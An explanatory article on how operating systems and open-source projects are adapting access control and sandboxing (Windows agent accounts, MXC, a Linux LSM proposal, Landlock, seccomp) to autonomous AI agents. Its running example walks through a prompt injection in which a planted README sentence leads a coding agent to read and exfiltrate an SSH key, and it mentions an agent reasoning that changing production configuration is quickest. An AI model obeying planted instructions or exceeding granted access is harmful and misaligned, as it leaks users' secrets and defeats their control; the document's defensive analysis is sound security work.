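# How operating system and open-source security communities are adapting to autonomous AI agents

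## How operating systems grant access, and where AI agents fit badly

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's other programs and controls what each may do with files, devices and the network. Its core, the kernel, enforces those limits. To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses. Many of the rules the kernel applies date from the 1970s, when the problem was to keep people who shared a machine out of each other's files.

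In an AI agent, a much newer kind of program, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In this loop, a controlling program called the runtime sends the model a list of messages containing the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools. The runtime runs the tool, adds the output to the list and sends the list back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

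Autonomous AI agents usually run under their user's account, with that user's permissions. Since 2025, maintainers of kernels, container systems and browsers have been arguing about whether that is acceptable and what should replace it. Their arguments center on the old question of how a computer establishes who is making a request.

### Principals and what they may do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". On Unix and its descendants, such as Linux, the principal is in practice a user account, which the kernel represents by a number called the user ID. A person has an account, and a background service such as a mail server may have one too. Accounts also belong to groups, which have their own numbers.

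The kernel attaches these numbers to every process, or running program. *Credentials in Linux*, by the kernel developer Howells, splits each access decision into a subject (nearly always a process), an object such as a file, and an action such as reading. The kernel checks the credentials of the subject and object against one or more sets of rules. For an ordinary file, the basic rules are nine bits, three each for the file's owner, its group and everyone else, which permit or forbid reading, writing and execution. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses the owner's bits if the user IDs match, the group's bits if only a group matches, and the last set otherwise. A file can also have an access control list, which names further users and groups. The administrator's account, root, bypasses nearly all of these checks.

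Windows achieves the same result with different data structures. When someone logs on, the system creates an access token that lists the identifiers of the user and the user's groups, and any special privileges. Every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy, as Microsoft's *access tokens* explains. Each protected object has an access control list, and each entry in the list allows or denies certain rights to one user or group. Microsoft's *interaction between threads and securable objects* describes how the system goes through the entries that match the token until it can grant or deny the request. Rights from different entries add up, so if one entry lets the user write and another lets the user's group read, the process can do both.

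Processes inherit these credentials. On Linux, a process starts another by copying itself, and the copy then usually loads a different program. The child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the real user ID, which determines who owns the process, stays the same when the new program loads. So once the login program has set the shell to run as the user, a text editor started from the shell also runs as the user, as does any program the editor starts.

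Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permissions a program holds because of who started it, whether or not its task needs them. The program names a file and an operation, the kernel looks up the process's identity, and nothing in the request records what the access is for. On most desktops, a calculator could read its user's tax returns. This arrangement made some sense because an editor has to open whatever file the user picks, nobody can list those files beforehand, and it was convenient to treat a program as an extension of the person who ran it. Unix and Windows mostly adopted access lists, although Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already contained the main alternative, a "ticket-oriented" system in which a principal holds one unforgeable ticket for each object it may use.

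### Layers of isolation

A sandbox is any arrangement that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. Operating systems provide several mechanisms for building one, which differ mainly in how much the restricted program still shares with the rest of the machine (the host). The mechanisms below are ordered from weaker to stronger, but only roughly, because they guard against different things and engineers tend to combine them.

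File permissions separate users from each other, but not programs running as the same user. Those programs share all of that user's files, as well as the kernel and the network.

A Linux Security Module (LSM) is kernel code that can refuse an action at fixed checkpoints, after the ordinary permission checks. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, stresses that the framework adds no protection by itself and only gives modules a place to attach. *Linux Security Module Usage*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists SELinux and AppArmor among the larger modules. SELinux labels every process and file, and lets a process act on a file only if a rule allows it. Landlock, a newer module, lets an ordinary program restrict itself and its children without administrator rights. A program under an LSM still shares the host's kernel, files and network, but the kernel refuses more of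 its actions.

Seccomp is a Linux facility that filters which system calls a process may make. A filter can examine a call's number and direct arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer into memory, where a file's name is stored. It can therefore block a process from opening any files, but it cannot select which files to allow by name. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." A filtered process still shares everything that its permitted calls can reach, although less of the kernel is exposed to attack.

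Namespaces change which resources a process can refer to. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace makes the processes inside it appear to have their own isolated copy of a global resource, such as the file tree, the process list or the set of network interfaces. Processes inside and outside the namespace still share one kernel. Linux control groups (cgroups) cap the memory and processor time that a set of processes can use.

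A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files, network and resources. Tools such as Docker build containers by combining existing kernel mechanisms, namely namespaces and control groups, usually with a seccomp filter and an LSM profile. Because all containers on a machine share the kernel, one serious kernel flaw can endanger all of them.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. It shares with the host only the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that divides that machine up. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few emulated devices, which leaves less code to attack. Neither protects what the owner puts inside from the programs running there, so a password copied into a virtual machine is as exposed to those programs as it would be outside.

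Browsers enforce a different kind of boundary, inside a single application. They separate websites by origin (the scheme, host and port in an address), so a script from one site cannot read another site's pages even when the same user has both open. Modern browsers reinforce this separation by running sites in separate, restricted processes. The sites still share the browser and the user's operating system account.

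### A README and an SSH key

A program that a developer starts from a terminal ordinarily gets only the weakest of these layers. Suppose a developer with user ID 1000 downloads a project, starts a coding agent in its directory and asks it to get the tests running. Someone has planted a sentence in the project's README, the text file that introduces it to newcomers, telling AI assistants to open the developer's SSH key, the secret file that logs the developer in to other machines. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in a page, file or message and follows it as an instruction. Models ignore many such attempts, but suppose this one works.

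1. The developer types the agent's name. The shell copies itself and loads the agent, and the new process has user ID 1000. Nothing in its credentials marks it as an agent.

2. The agent opens the README. The kernel walks along the path and checks at each directory that the process may search it. It then compares the process's user ID with the file's owner, finds a match, and applies the owner's bits, which permit reading. Next come the LSM's checkpoints, which on this machine have no objection.

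3. The runtime adds the README's text to the message list and sends the list to the model. For the kernel this is a process handling its own memory and then using a network connection that it needs at every turn of the loop. No check applies to the meaning of the text.

4. The model replies with a request to read the key. The runtime carries it out, perhaps through a child shell, which also has user ID 1000. The kernel walks through the home directory into the directory that holds the keys. The permissions here are usually the strictest the developer has: the owner may enter and read, and nobody else may. The process belongs to the owner, so the kernel allows the read.

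5. The key is now in the message list, and the runtime sends it to the model's provider on the next turn. A further command could send it anywhere else, since Linux by default lets an ordinary user open outgoing connections.

The kernel worked correctly at each of these steps. User 1000 may read a file that user 1000 owns, and the strict permissions on the key are meant to keep *other* users out.

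The LSM blocks nothing in steps 2 and 4, even though SELinux is designed to refuse access that file permissions allow. SELinux checks its rules after the file permissions and denies whatever no rule explicitly allows, as Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Introduction* notes. But Red Hat's enterprise Linux assigns every user by default to a category named "unconfined", on which SELinux places only minimal restrictions, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Managing confined and unconfined users*. An administrator can move the developer to a stricter category, but the ready-made ones are based on people's jobs and fit this case poorly, because the developer's job has not changed. The standard category for regular users has what Red Hat calls "full user permissions", including network access, so the key would probably remain accessible. The guest category has no network access, so an agent that relies on a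 remote model could not run there.

Linux has one defence against a related trick. A "confused deputy" is a program with legitimate authority that somebody else induces to misuse it. To prevent one version of this, the kernel stores the credentials of the process that opened a file with the open file. Howells advises that later checks use those credentials, in case the file has since passed to a more privileged process. The agent is also a confused deputy, but the safeguard doesn't help here because only one set of credentials is involved. A passphrase on the key would help more, since the agent would then obtain only an encrypted file, but the developer has to set the passphrase and the kernel plays no part in it.

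### What is new about agents

The project's own test script could also have stolen the key with no AI involved, and developers have been running strangers' code with full permissions for decades. But that older attack requires the developer to run something hostile, whereas in the README case the agent only has to read the hostile text.

Agents fit badly partly because their behaviour is not fixed in advance. With an ordinary program, an administrator can study what it does, list the files it needs and write a policy to match. SELinux supports this, and can confine a single application even when its user is unconfined. For an agent, the list is hard to write. Pirch and colleagues make this point about "skills", the written instructions with which users extend some agents. A skill looks like a procedure, but it only describes how to reach a goal, and the same skill can lead to different tool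 calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, generalise this, claiming that operating systems assume deterministic programs with stable intent. That is somewhat too strong, since a shell or a Python interpreter also does whatever its input dictates. But someone can read a whole script before running it, which isn't possible with an agent's commands because the model produces them as it works.

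An agent's input can also redirect it. Malicious files have hijacked document viewers for years, but those attacks rely on bugs and stop working once developers fix them. Hijacking an agent doesn't require a bug, because the agent is built to follow written instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, the text the model works from. All four also enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. IronClaw has security as a main design goal, and NemoClaw exists to wrap another agent in a protective runtime, so carelessness by hobbyists alone does not explain these weaknesses. Written warnings to the model don't solve the problem, since only the model applies them and later text can override them.

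Pirch and colleagues deliberately excluded coding agents, reasoning that such agents' tools and privileges are more tightly controlled. Their result about file restrictions may well not carry over to the README example, but the shared context very likely does, because the agent's loop puts tool output in the same list as the user's request.

Finally, every program in a sense acts for someone else, but an agent also makes choices that its user has not made and may never see. The system's records will still show that user 1000 read the key. If the principal is the party held accountable, the records identify the wrong one. Sharma and Shah argue that a process cannot represent "intent, goal progress, delegation context, or policy compliance", and they want the agent to be a separate principal, with limited authority that its owner can revoke. Pirch and colleagues instead treat the language model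 as the untrusted user, the runtime as the kernel, and tools as system calls. They conclude that established techniques can mitigate many of the flaws, though some agent abilities remain insecure by design.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Sharma and Shah say their architecture does not require changes to the kernel. Pirch and colleagues' more conservative conclusion has better support for now, because they tested running systems, while Sharma and Shah propose a design. Some remedy is almost certainly needed, as Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 entries for OpenClaw in the public catalogue of security flaws since its release in November 2025, five of them critical.

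### Earlier cases that forced new boundaries

Operating systems have had to redraw their security boundaries before. They adopted user IDs to protect people's files from one another on shared machines. Even then, researchers recognized a harder problem, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary lists as "confinement": letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The developer with the README would like roughly the same protection.

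The next change came with phones, where people installed software from thousands of strangers and it no longer made sense to treat each app as an extension of the phone's owner. Android's designers used the mechanism that had separated users to separate apps, so each app has its own user ID and by default cannot open another app's private files. Microsoft is now trying a similar idea in Windows, with separate accounts for agents. The problem was more serious in browsers, where a user might have a bank and a malicious page open in neighbouring tabs, so browsers separate pages by origin.

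In all of these cases, the designers could identify the parties in advance, whether users, apps or sites, and put a boundary between them. With the README, the hostile sentence and the developer's request end up in the same list inside the same process. The agent can't simply ignore instructions in files, because a legitimate README is full of them ("install these packages, then run this command") and the developer wants the agent to follow those. A boundary around the whole agent can limit the damage from a bad instruction but can't distinguish it from a good one.

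### How open-source projects decide

Much of the software that would hold such a boundary is open source, and no single company can change it on its own. A maintainer decides which changes enter a part of a project and looks after that code from then on. In Linux, a developer proposes a change by emailing a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, to a public mailing list. Other developers criticise it, and the author revises and resends it, sometimes over many rounds. If the relevant maintainer accepts the patch, it goes on to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still releases its main version. Developers call that version "upstream", and to upstream code is to have it accepted there. Container and browser projects work similarly, though most review changes on websites. Companies put up with the process because they would otherwise have to keep reworking their changes as the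 kernel develops.

Agreeing on the LSM framework, a neutral set of checkpoints, took well over two years, even with a government agency interested and Torvalds open to the idea. In March 2001 the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, then a separate patch, to the kernel's developers. Several rival projects maintained their own security patches. According to Smalley and colleagues, Torvalds responded that he would consider a general framework that could support any of the competing designs. The company WireX started the work, several of the rivals joined in, and the result entered the main kernel in December 2003. A new module that uses the framework faces a lower bar, at least in the written requirements. An older edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development* asks developers to document what their module protects against and when someone would want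 to use it.

The strictest rule is that kernel developers must not break the user-space interface (uAPI), the part of the kernel that programs call directly. A program that works on today's kernel should work on later ones, so developers can add to the interface but can rarely remove anything. For example, a new seccomp option that restarts certain interrupted calls has no effect on programs that do not request it. The Landlock interface has grown through numbered versions, and *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) shows how a program first checks which version the kernel supports and then drops any restriction the kernel does not offer. Version 4 added control over TCP connections, and version 10 added control over UDP, the other main way of sending data across a network.

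The promise makes reviewers wary of any proposal for a fast-moving field. If the kernel added a system call for AI agents and agents then began to work differently, the maintainers would still have to support the call for as long as any program used it.

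## Giving an agent its own identity in Windows and Linux

In the README example, the kernel let the agent read the SSH key because the process and the key had the same owner. The most direct remedy is to give the agent its own account, so that the owners differ. Microsoft applied this idea to desktop agents in October 2025, when it announced an experimental version of Copilot Actions, an agent that looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls through a user's programs and files. Linux has no special account type for agents, but in March 2026 a developer proposed labeling their processes instead.

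### The Windows agent account

Microsoft promised agents a separate "standard" account, one without administrator rights, in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The programs that Copilot Actions operates run under this account, not the logged-on user's. Microsoft compares letting the agent see a file to sharing one with a relative or coworker who uses the same PC.

The comparison is close to literal, because Windows already separates users who share a machine. Suppose the developer with the README works on Windows and the agent runs this way. The key is in the developer's profile directory, and its access control list has an entry for the developer. The agent's access token contains a different user identifier, which matches no entry on the list, so Windows denies the read even if nobody foresaw the attack or wrote a rule about keys.

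Separate accounts are not enough if programs share a desktop, because the programs can still read the same clipboard and often send input to each other's windows. Microsoft therefore puts the agent in an "agent workspace", which in the first preview was a separate Windows session with its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), this is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine and lets the user keep working while the agent runs. The user can also watch the agent and take over from it. Windows counts the agent as another user, so it may warn that "Someone else is still using this PC" if the user shuts down the computer during a Copilot Actions conversation.

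Access to the user's files works as follows.

1. An administrator of the PC turns on the experimental agentic features, which are off by default. The setting then applies to everyone who uses the machine, including people who never wanted an agent.

2. The agent needs a file from the user's profile directory. It can request six "known folders" there, namely Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

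3. Windows asks the user for consent. A settings page for each agent lets the user allow access always, have Windows ask every time, or refuse it.

4. If the user agrees, the agent's account gets read and write access, which shows up in the folders' access control settings. From then on Windows checks the agent's requests against those lists as it would for any other account.

Microsoft added the consent in step 3 later. In the earlier preview, turning the feature on gave agents access to all six folders if they needed them, and users could limit this only by turning the feature off. That fit poorly with Microsoft's principle that an agent should obtain only what its user explicitly permits. Preview builds had the prompt and the per-agent settings by December 2025. The choice still covers all six folders together, so a user who wants help sorting photographs must also give the agent access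 to Documents, which probably contains private files such as tax returns.

Microsoft also requires that an agent never have more rights than the user who started it. Access lists don't guarantee this by themselves. If an administrator added the agent's account to the list for a folder that the user cannot open, Windows would let the agent in. The designers therefore have to uphold the limit each time they grant access. Microsoft also wants an agent's privileges to be "granular, specific and time bound". Read and write access to six whole folders does not meet that standard.

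An agent that integrates with Windows must carry a digital signature from a trusted source. If the agent turns out to be malicious or badly made, Windows can block it once its signature is no longer trusted. The signature identifies who made the agent, which helps against fakes, but a legitimate, signed agent can still follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it reads.

### What Microsoft promises to defend

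Microsoft says the workspace rests on "recognized security boundaries" that it will defend under its usual servicing criteria, its rules for deciding which flaws need a security update. Under this promise, the company should treat a bug that lets an agent reach from its session into the user's as a vulnerability and fix it, which is a substantial commitment for an experimental feature.

It very likely doesn't cover an agent that misuses its legitimate access. In the same announcement, Microsoft warns that prompt injection, which it calls "cross-prompt injection", could lead to stolen data or installed malware. If the user has given the agent access to the six folders and an attacker plants an instruction to collect the tax returns, the agent has permission to read them and crosses no boundary by doing so.

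Windows also runs many agents' tools under an agent account. These tools are small server programs that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, a contained MCP server has no direct access to the user's credentials, settings or open windows, and it needs permission to access the user's files. But it can access the internet and run programs in the agent's session. The separate account therefore limits the data an attacker can reach, but probably doesn't stop the agent from sending that data elsewhere.

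Consent also covers more than a user might expect. The user grants access to the host app (the program they talk to), and every MCP server that the app uses then gets the same access. A user who approves a request from a photo tool may also have approved it for a calendar tool. Microsoft states this in a note to developers, which users are unlikely to read.

Press coverage of the preview focused on the dangers, although SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* took them from Microsoft's own warnings, not independent tests. One of Microsoft's stated goals is that users approve every request for their data and every action, yet the settings include a permanent "allow". Asking every time might be no better, since people tend to stop reading prompts that appear constantly. Another goal is a tamper-evident log, which Microsoft wrote that Windows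 *should* be able to use to verify what an agent did.

### From separate accounts to tagged processes

By November 2025 the workspace was in private preview. Microsoft said in *Preparing for what’s next* (2025) that it attributed everything in the workspace to a distinct agent identity. It also gave IT departments policies to enable or disable workspaces, and said they could track agents' actions with the account and event-log tools they already used.

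In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a kit with which developers declare the files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows enforces those limits. Developers can choose between kinds of container that treat identity differently. Process isolation runs the code in the user's own environment but blocks access to files and network domains outside its policy. Microsoft recommends this for coding agents, which have to stay responsive, and GitHub's command-line Copilot has adopted it. Session isolation continues the 2025 design, giving the agent a distinct account and a separate desktop and clipboard. The agent's identity is then either local to the PC or comes from Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory of accounts.

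In June 2026, Microsoft warned in MXC's public repository that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat an MXC profile as a security boundary. The promise that came with the workspace therefore did not cover the first version of MXC. MXC also ran on Linux and macOS, using existing sandboxing tools, but it offered session isolation only on Windows, where the feature was still experimental and required a test build.

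Microsoft made MXC generally available in October 2026. Its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, argues that "An agent cannot be its own security authority", and gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may need to read the production server's configuration, and it might reasonably conclude that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish. Because the agent does not control the policy, it cannot grant itself permission to make the change.

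Work on agent identity lagged behind containment. Microsoft said in the same announcement that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that policies for MXC containers in Intune, the company's device-management service, were also due "soon". In November Microsoft announced that Intune could find agents on company PCs and block any PC with an unapproved agent from company data, but only in preview. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) found very few finished products among that month's Intune and Windows 365 announcements. He reads the private previews as a statement of direction and would not include them in a rollout plan.

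For coding agents, Microsoft has since settled on a quite different approach from the 2025 account. In the example in its *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, as of late November 2026, the agent "runs in the user's session". Windows can tag the agent's processes and access tokens to distinguish them from the user's in logs, and the agent's tool calls and generated code can run in containers. The document described Entra's part as still to come.

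Microsoft no longer expects developers to run a coding agent under a separate account, which was the first of its 2025 principles. This isn't strictly a reversal, because those principles applied to agents that used particular new Windows features, and session isolation still provides a separate account for agents that suit it. Microsoft says the reason for the change is speed. Another likely reason is that a coding agent needs the developer's compilers, settings and repository access, which all belong to the developer's account. Someone would have to share each of these with the second account, weakening the separation each time.

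Windows denies access to an unknown account by default, but tagging a process does not restrict it, so any restriction has to come from the container. Protection therefore depends on which parts of the agent run inside the container. Developers can use MXC to contain only the generated code and tools, or the entire agent. If the runtime reads files itself and stays outside the container, the SSH key is as exposed as before, though the log will now show that an agent took it.

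### A label on Linux credentials

A Linux administrator can already create an ordinary account for an agent and share a project directory with it through a group. Linux lacks supporting features such as automatic account creation and a consent prompt, and its kernel does not distinguish an agent's account from a person's.

Jamie Lindsey (2026) wanted to supply that notion through a Linux Security Module, but the public discussion concerned more basic work, the second version of a five-patch series titled *rust: lsm: introduce safe Rust abstractions for the LSM framework*. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rules out many of the memory errors common in C, the kernel's main language. Writing a security module comfortably in Rust requires "abstractions", wrappers that present the kernel's C functions in a form the Rust compiler can check. Lindsey's series contained such wrappers and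 a small sample module that used them.

Alice Ryhl, who works on Rust support in the kernel, asked on March 11, "What is the intended end-user of these abstractions?" Wrappers need upkeep whenever the C code beneath them changes, and they benefit nobody unless a real module depends on them. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, had raised a related point. Judging by Lindsey's answer, Moore did not think an example module was enough to justify the series. He had also pointed to earlier work, and there was guidance on what a new LSM must provide.

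Lindsey replied the same day that the intended user was "a real, policy-enforcing LSM for autonomous agent workloads". The sample was only meant to test that a kernel with the wrappers would boot, and Lindsey took the blame for not making this clear in the cover letter.

The Linux kernel keeps a process's user and group IDs in a record called `struct cred`. The LSM framework lets each module attach its own data to that record, in what developers call a security blob, and Lindsey's planned module would store the agent's identity there. Each agent would also have a manifest listing the files it may access, the network destinations it may contact and how long a chain of child processes it may start. The module would compile the manifest into rules and check them at the LSM's checkpoints. It would also look for threats before a new program runs.

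In the README example, the agent would still have user ID 1000, but its credentials would also carry the label. When the agent starts a shell, the kernel copies the credentials, and the module can copy the label with them. If the shell then tries to open the SSH key, the file permissions allow it because the owner matches. Next, the kernel calls the module, which finds the label and looks up the manifest. If the manifest allows only the project directory, the module denies access. The developer's own shell also has user ID 1000 but no label, so it opens the key as usual.

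This has two advantages over a separate account. An LSM can only add refusals, so the agent can never exceed its user's rights, even if the designer forgets to enforce that limit. The developer's tools also keep working without having to be shared across accounts. The disadvantage is that everything depends on the manifest, and an agent's needs are hard to list in advance.

Lindsey's reply leaves open who would assign the label and what would happen when an agent asks a background service to act for it, since the service has its own credentials, without the label. Reviewers could also fairly ask what the module adds to SELinux, which already labels every process, and some developers doubt that agents need any new mechanism. At the time of the reply, reviewers had a sample and a one-paragraph description of what it was for. Lindsey promised to read the work Moore had linked and to resubmit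 the wrappers with the real module.

### Identity between machines

A label in one kernel's memory has no meaning on another computer. This is a problem when an agent hands part of its task to a second agent in a different data centre, which then has to decide whether to believe what the first claims about itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grimlock* that developers tend to put identity and delegation checks in the application's own code, where they are hard to enforce consistently and hard to audit. Their system moves the checks into the sandbox's network path and leaves the agent's code unchanged.

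1. An agent in a sandbox opens a connection to another agent in the usual way. Small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, using a facility called eBPF, intercept the traffic and make it pass through a guard.

2. The guard sets up an encrypted connection using TLS 1.3, the protocol that also protects web traffic. Attestation follows, in which a machine supplies cryptographic evidence about itself. Grimlock ties the evidence to this particular connection, so an attacker who copies it cannot present it on another one.

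3. The guard decides whether to authorise the communication. If so, it issues a "scope token" that records what the sender is delegating. The token expires quickly and is also tied to the connection.

4. The guard at the other end checks the identity, the scope and the connection again. It passes the decrypted message to the receiving sandbox only if the checks succeed.

An agent cannot skip these checks by leaving out a line of code, which is an improvement on trusting each application to get them right. However, the checks cover only communication. A guard on the network path would not detect an agent reading a key from its own disk. It would also allow a request within the agent's scope, even if the agent sent it because of a planted instruction.

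### Whose wish an action serves

That last limit applies to every design here. With an identity, the system can determine which program made a request, but in the README case the agent would act under the same account or label whether it was following the developer or the planted sentence. A log could show that the coding agent read a file in Documents, but an investigator would still need the message list to learn why.

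The problem grows when several people share an agent. In a post on such agents, Microsoft says that one agent may serve readers, operators and administrators at once, so the system has to check who is making a request and with what authority, as well as whether the agent may carry it out. An account with all the rights administrators need may let a reader do things through the agent that the reader could not do directly, while an account with only readers' rights would make the agent useless to administrators. The solution is to send the requester's identity along with the agent's. Grimlock's scope tokens are a step in this direction, since they record a delegation as well as a sender.

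A separate identity also fails if somebody gives the agent the user's own credentials. Suppose the developer gives the agent a Windows account that cannot read the SSH key, then wants it to upload code to GitHub. The quick solution is to copy in the developer's GitHub token, a string that the site accepts in place of a password. The agent can then do whatever the token permits, and GitHub's records attribute its actions to the developer, even if Windows keeps an accurate log.

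Microsoft has avoided this in Windows 365 for Agents, a service that runs agents on PCs in its cloud. Microsoft says these agents never reuse or impersonate a user's credentials. An agent's tokens work only on the cloud PC it is using, and Microsoft resets that PC before anyone uses it again. For services that accept only user accounts, an organisation can create one for the agent in the Entra directory, and that account can have a mailbox and join chats like an employee's. This works because Microsoft runs both the machines and the directory. Other services would have to issue separate credentials for agents before developers could stop lending agents their personal ones.

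Self-hosted agents are in a worse position. In its advice on running OpenClaw, Microsoft (2026) notes that these agents often run close to sensitive developer credentials. It adds that if an agent can browse the web and install extensions, its owner should assume it will eventually process malicious input.

Giving an agent its own identity leaves open who answers for it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability, which presumes that some person is responsible for it. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's monitoring service, since May 2026, and Microsoft (2026) lists "who owns each agent" among the questions this raises. In *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, Noureen (2026) expects companies to need new governance processes as well as stronger identity management. If an agent's owner leaves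 the company and nobody takes the agent over, its account will still produce clear log entries, but there will be no one to ask about them.

Even so, there is a good case for giving an agent a separate identity when it needs little access to what belongs to its user. An agent that renames photographs can have its own account and one shared folder, so a planted instruction could do only modest harm. The case is weaker for coding agents, which need access to much of what the developer has. For them, the restrictions matter more than which account the agent runs under, and a Linux program can already impose many of those restrictions on itself without a new identity.

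## Confining agents with existing Linux process controls

Linux users can confine an agent's commands without root by using Landlock and seccomp, two kernel facilities that let a process give up access it already has. To run a command the model requested, the agent's runtime can copy itself and have the copy apply the restrictions before loading the command. The command therefore never runs unrestricted, and the runtime keeps its own access.

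### How Landlock works

A Landlock policy is a list of permissions called a ruleset. A program builds and applies one as follows, according to Salaün.

1. After checking the kernel's Landlock version, the program creates a ruleset and declares the rights it handles, such as reading files, creating files or connecting over TCP. The kernel will deny every handled right unless a rule allows it, and will leave other rights alone. The one exception is moving or linking files between directories, which any ruleset denies by default.

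2. The program adds rules. For files, it opens a directory and tells the kernel which rights to allow there, and the rule covers everything beneath that directory. For the network, it gives a port number and an action, such as connecting out to TCP port 443.

3. The program turns on a setting called `no_new_privs`, which stops it from gaining privileges by starting another program. Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with root's privileges whoever starts them. A restricted process could otherwise start one of these under limits it does not expect, and it might become a confused deputy.

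4. The program applies the ruleset to itself. Nothing can lift the restrictions afterwards. The process can stack further rulesets on top, up to 16 in all, but each can only take access away.

5. Every child process inherits the restrictions, as do the child's own children.

The declaration in step 1 prevents kernel updates from breaking programs. If Landlock denied everything that a program didn't declare, each new kind of right would make existing sandboxes stricter. However, old policies don't benefit from new features. For example, the documentation had no UDP rules in March 2026, so a launcher that nobody has updated since then leaves UDP open even on the newest kernel.

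Landlock has no rule for denying a particular file. A ruleset grants access if any rule along the path grants it, so a developer cannot allow the whole home directory and then exclude the folder with the SSH keys. The developer has to list each permitted directory instead, which is safer but more work.

Landlock cannot yet stop a process from looking up a file's size or changing its permission bits, and it does not affect files that were already open when the ruleset took effect. Its network rules can restrict ports but not hosts. It does automatically stop a restricted process from using the kernel's debugging calls on a process outside the sandbox, such as the developer's editor. Since version 9 it can also block connections to local services through sockets in the file tree, because an agent's command could otherwise use a background service to act for it.

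### Seccomp filters and the hand-off to a supervisor

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs each time the restricted process makes a system call. It receives the call's number, its arguments and the processor architecture. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the filter can then allow the call, log and allow it, make it fail with an error, pass it to another program or kill the process. If a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result. An unprivileged process must turn on `no_new_privs` before it installs a filter, and the process's children inherit the filter. The documentation describes failing to check the architecture as the biggest pitfall, since the same number can refer to different system calls under different calling conventions.

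Because a filter cannot read file names in memory, it also avoids a race in which another thread could replace a name after the filter approves it but before the kernel uses it.

For decisions that need more information, seccomp can ask a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

1. When the process installs its filter, it requests a notification channel, and the supervisor receives one end of it.

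2. The process makes a call that the filter has marked for the supervisor. The kernel holds the call and sends a message that identifies the process, the call and its arguments.

3. The supervisor decides. If it has sufficient privileges, it can first read the process's memory, for example to find the address that the process wants to contact.

4. The supervisor replies with an error or a result, or tells the kernel to continue with the call. It can also open a file or connection itself and place it in the waiting process.

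If no supervisor is attached, the call fails.

The hand-off reintroduces the race. When the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the process's memory again, and another thread may have changed the address by then. The manual page, as reproduced by Arch Linux, warns that the feature is "not intended as a method implementing security policy". A supervisor can still avoid the race for many calls by copying the arguments, checking the copy and carrying out the operation itself.

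### A build, a key and an upload

Suppose the developer with the planted README sentence has an agent that applies one policy to every command it starts. The ruleset handles file access, TCP and UDP, and has three rules:

- Under `/usr`, which holds the system's programs and libraries, commands may read files, list directories and run programs.
- In the project folder they may do the same, and also create, change and delete files.
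- They may connect out to TCP port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses.

A seccomp filter also blocks a few system calls that no build needs, such as those that load code into the kernel. A real policy would need further rules for DNS lookups, which usually use port 53.

The agent first runs `make` to build the project. The kernel allows this because `make` is under `/usr`. `make` reads the source files and starts a compiler, which inherits the restrictions and writes its output to the project folder. If the compiler tries to write an intermediate file to `/tmp`, the kernel blocks it because no rule covers that directory. The developer then has to add a rule or give the compiler a temporary directory inside the project.

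Next, the agent follows the planted sentence and runs a command to print the SSH key. The process still has user ID 1000, so the file permissions allow the read. Landlock finds no rule for the key or any directory above it, so the command gets an error. The developer may never learn of this, because by default Landlock does not log denials for programs loaded after the ruleset took effect. The launcher has to request that logging, which would be useful here because a build that tries to read an SSH key is a good sign of an attack.

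Finally, suppose the planted sentence is an instruction to upload the project's source code to a site the project already uses. The command reads files it is allowed to read and connects to port 443, so the upload succeeds. A supervisor could check the destination against a list of permitted hosts, but this host is on the list. Publishing a release at the developer's request would use the same system calls, and the kernel has no record of what the developer wanted, so it can't distinguish the two.

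Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a case in which files left a sandbox through an approved host, even though the sandbox worked as designed. The company now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function reachable through it. Rules about individual web requests can narrow that access, but keeping secrets out of the sandbox is more reliable because commands run there cannot read or upload them.

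### Fixed rules and run-time decisions in Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source tool that confines agents' commands with Landlock and seccomp. The tool's main design decision is where to enforce each rule. The kernel enforces rules that can be settled before the command starts, such as which directories are readable or which ports are permitted. A supervisor handles only decisions that depend on run-time values, such as the address a program tries to contact. If neither can decide without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation.

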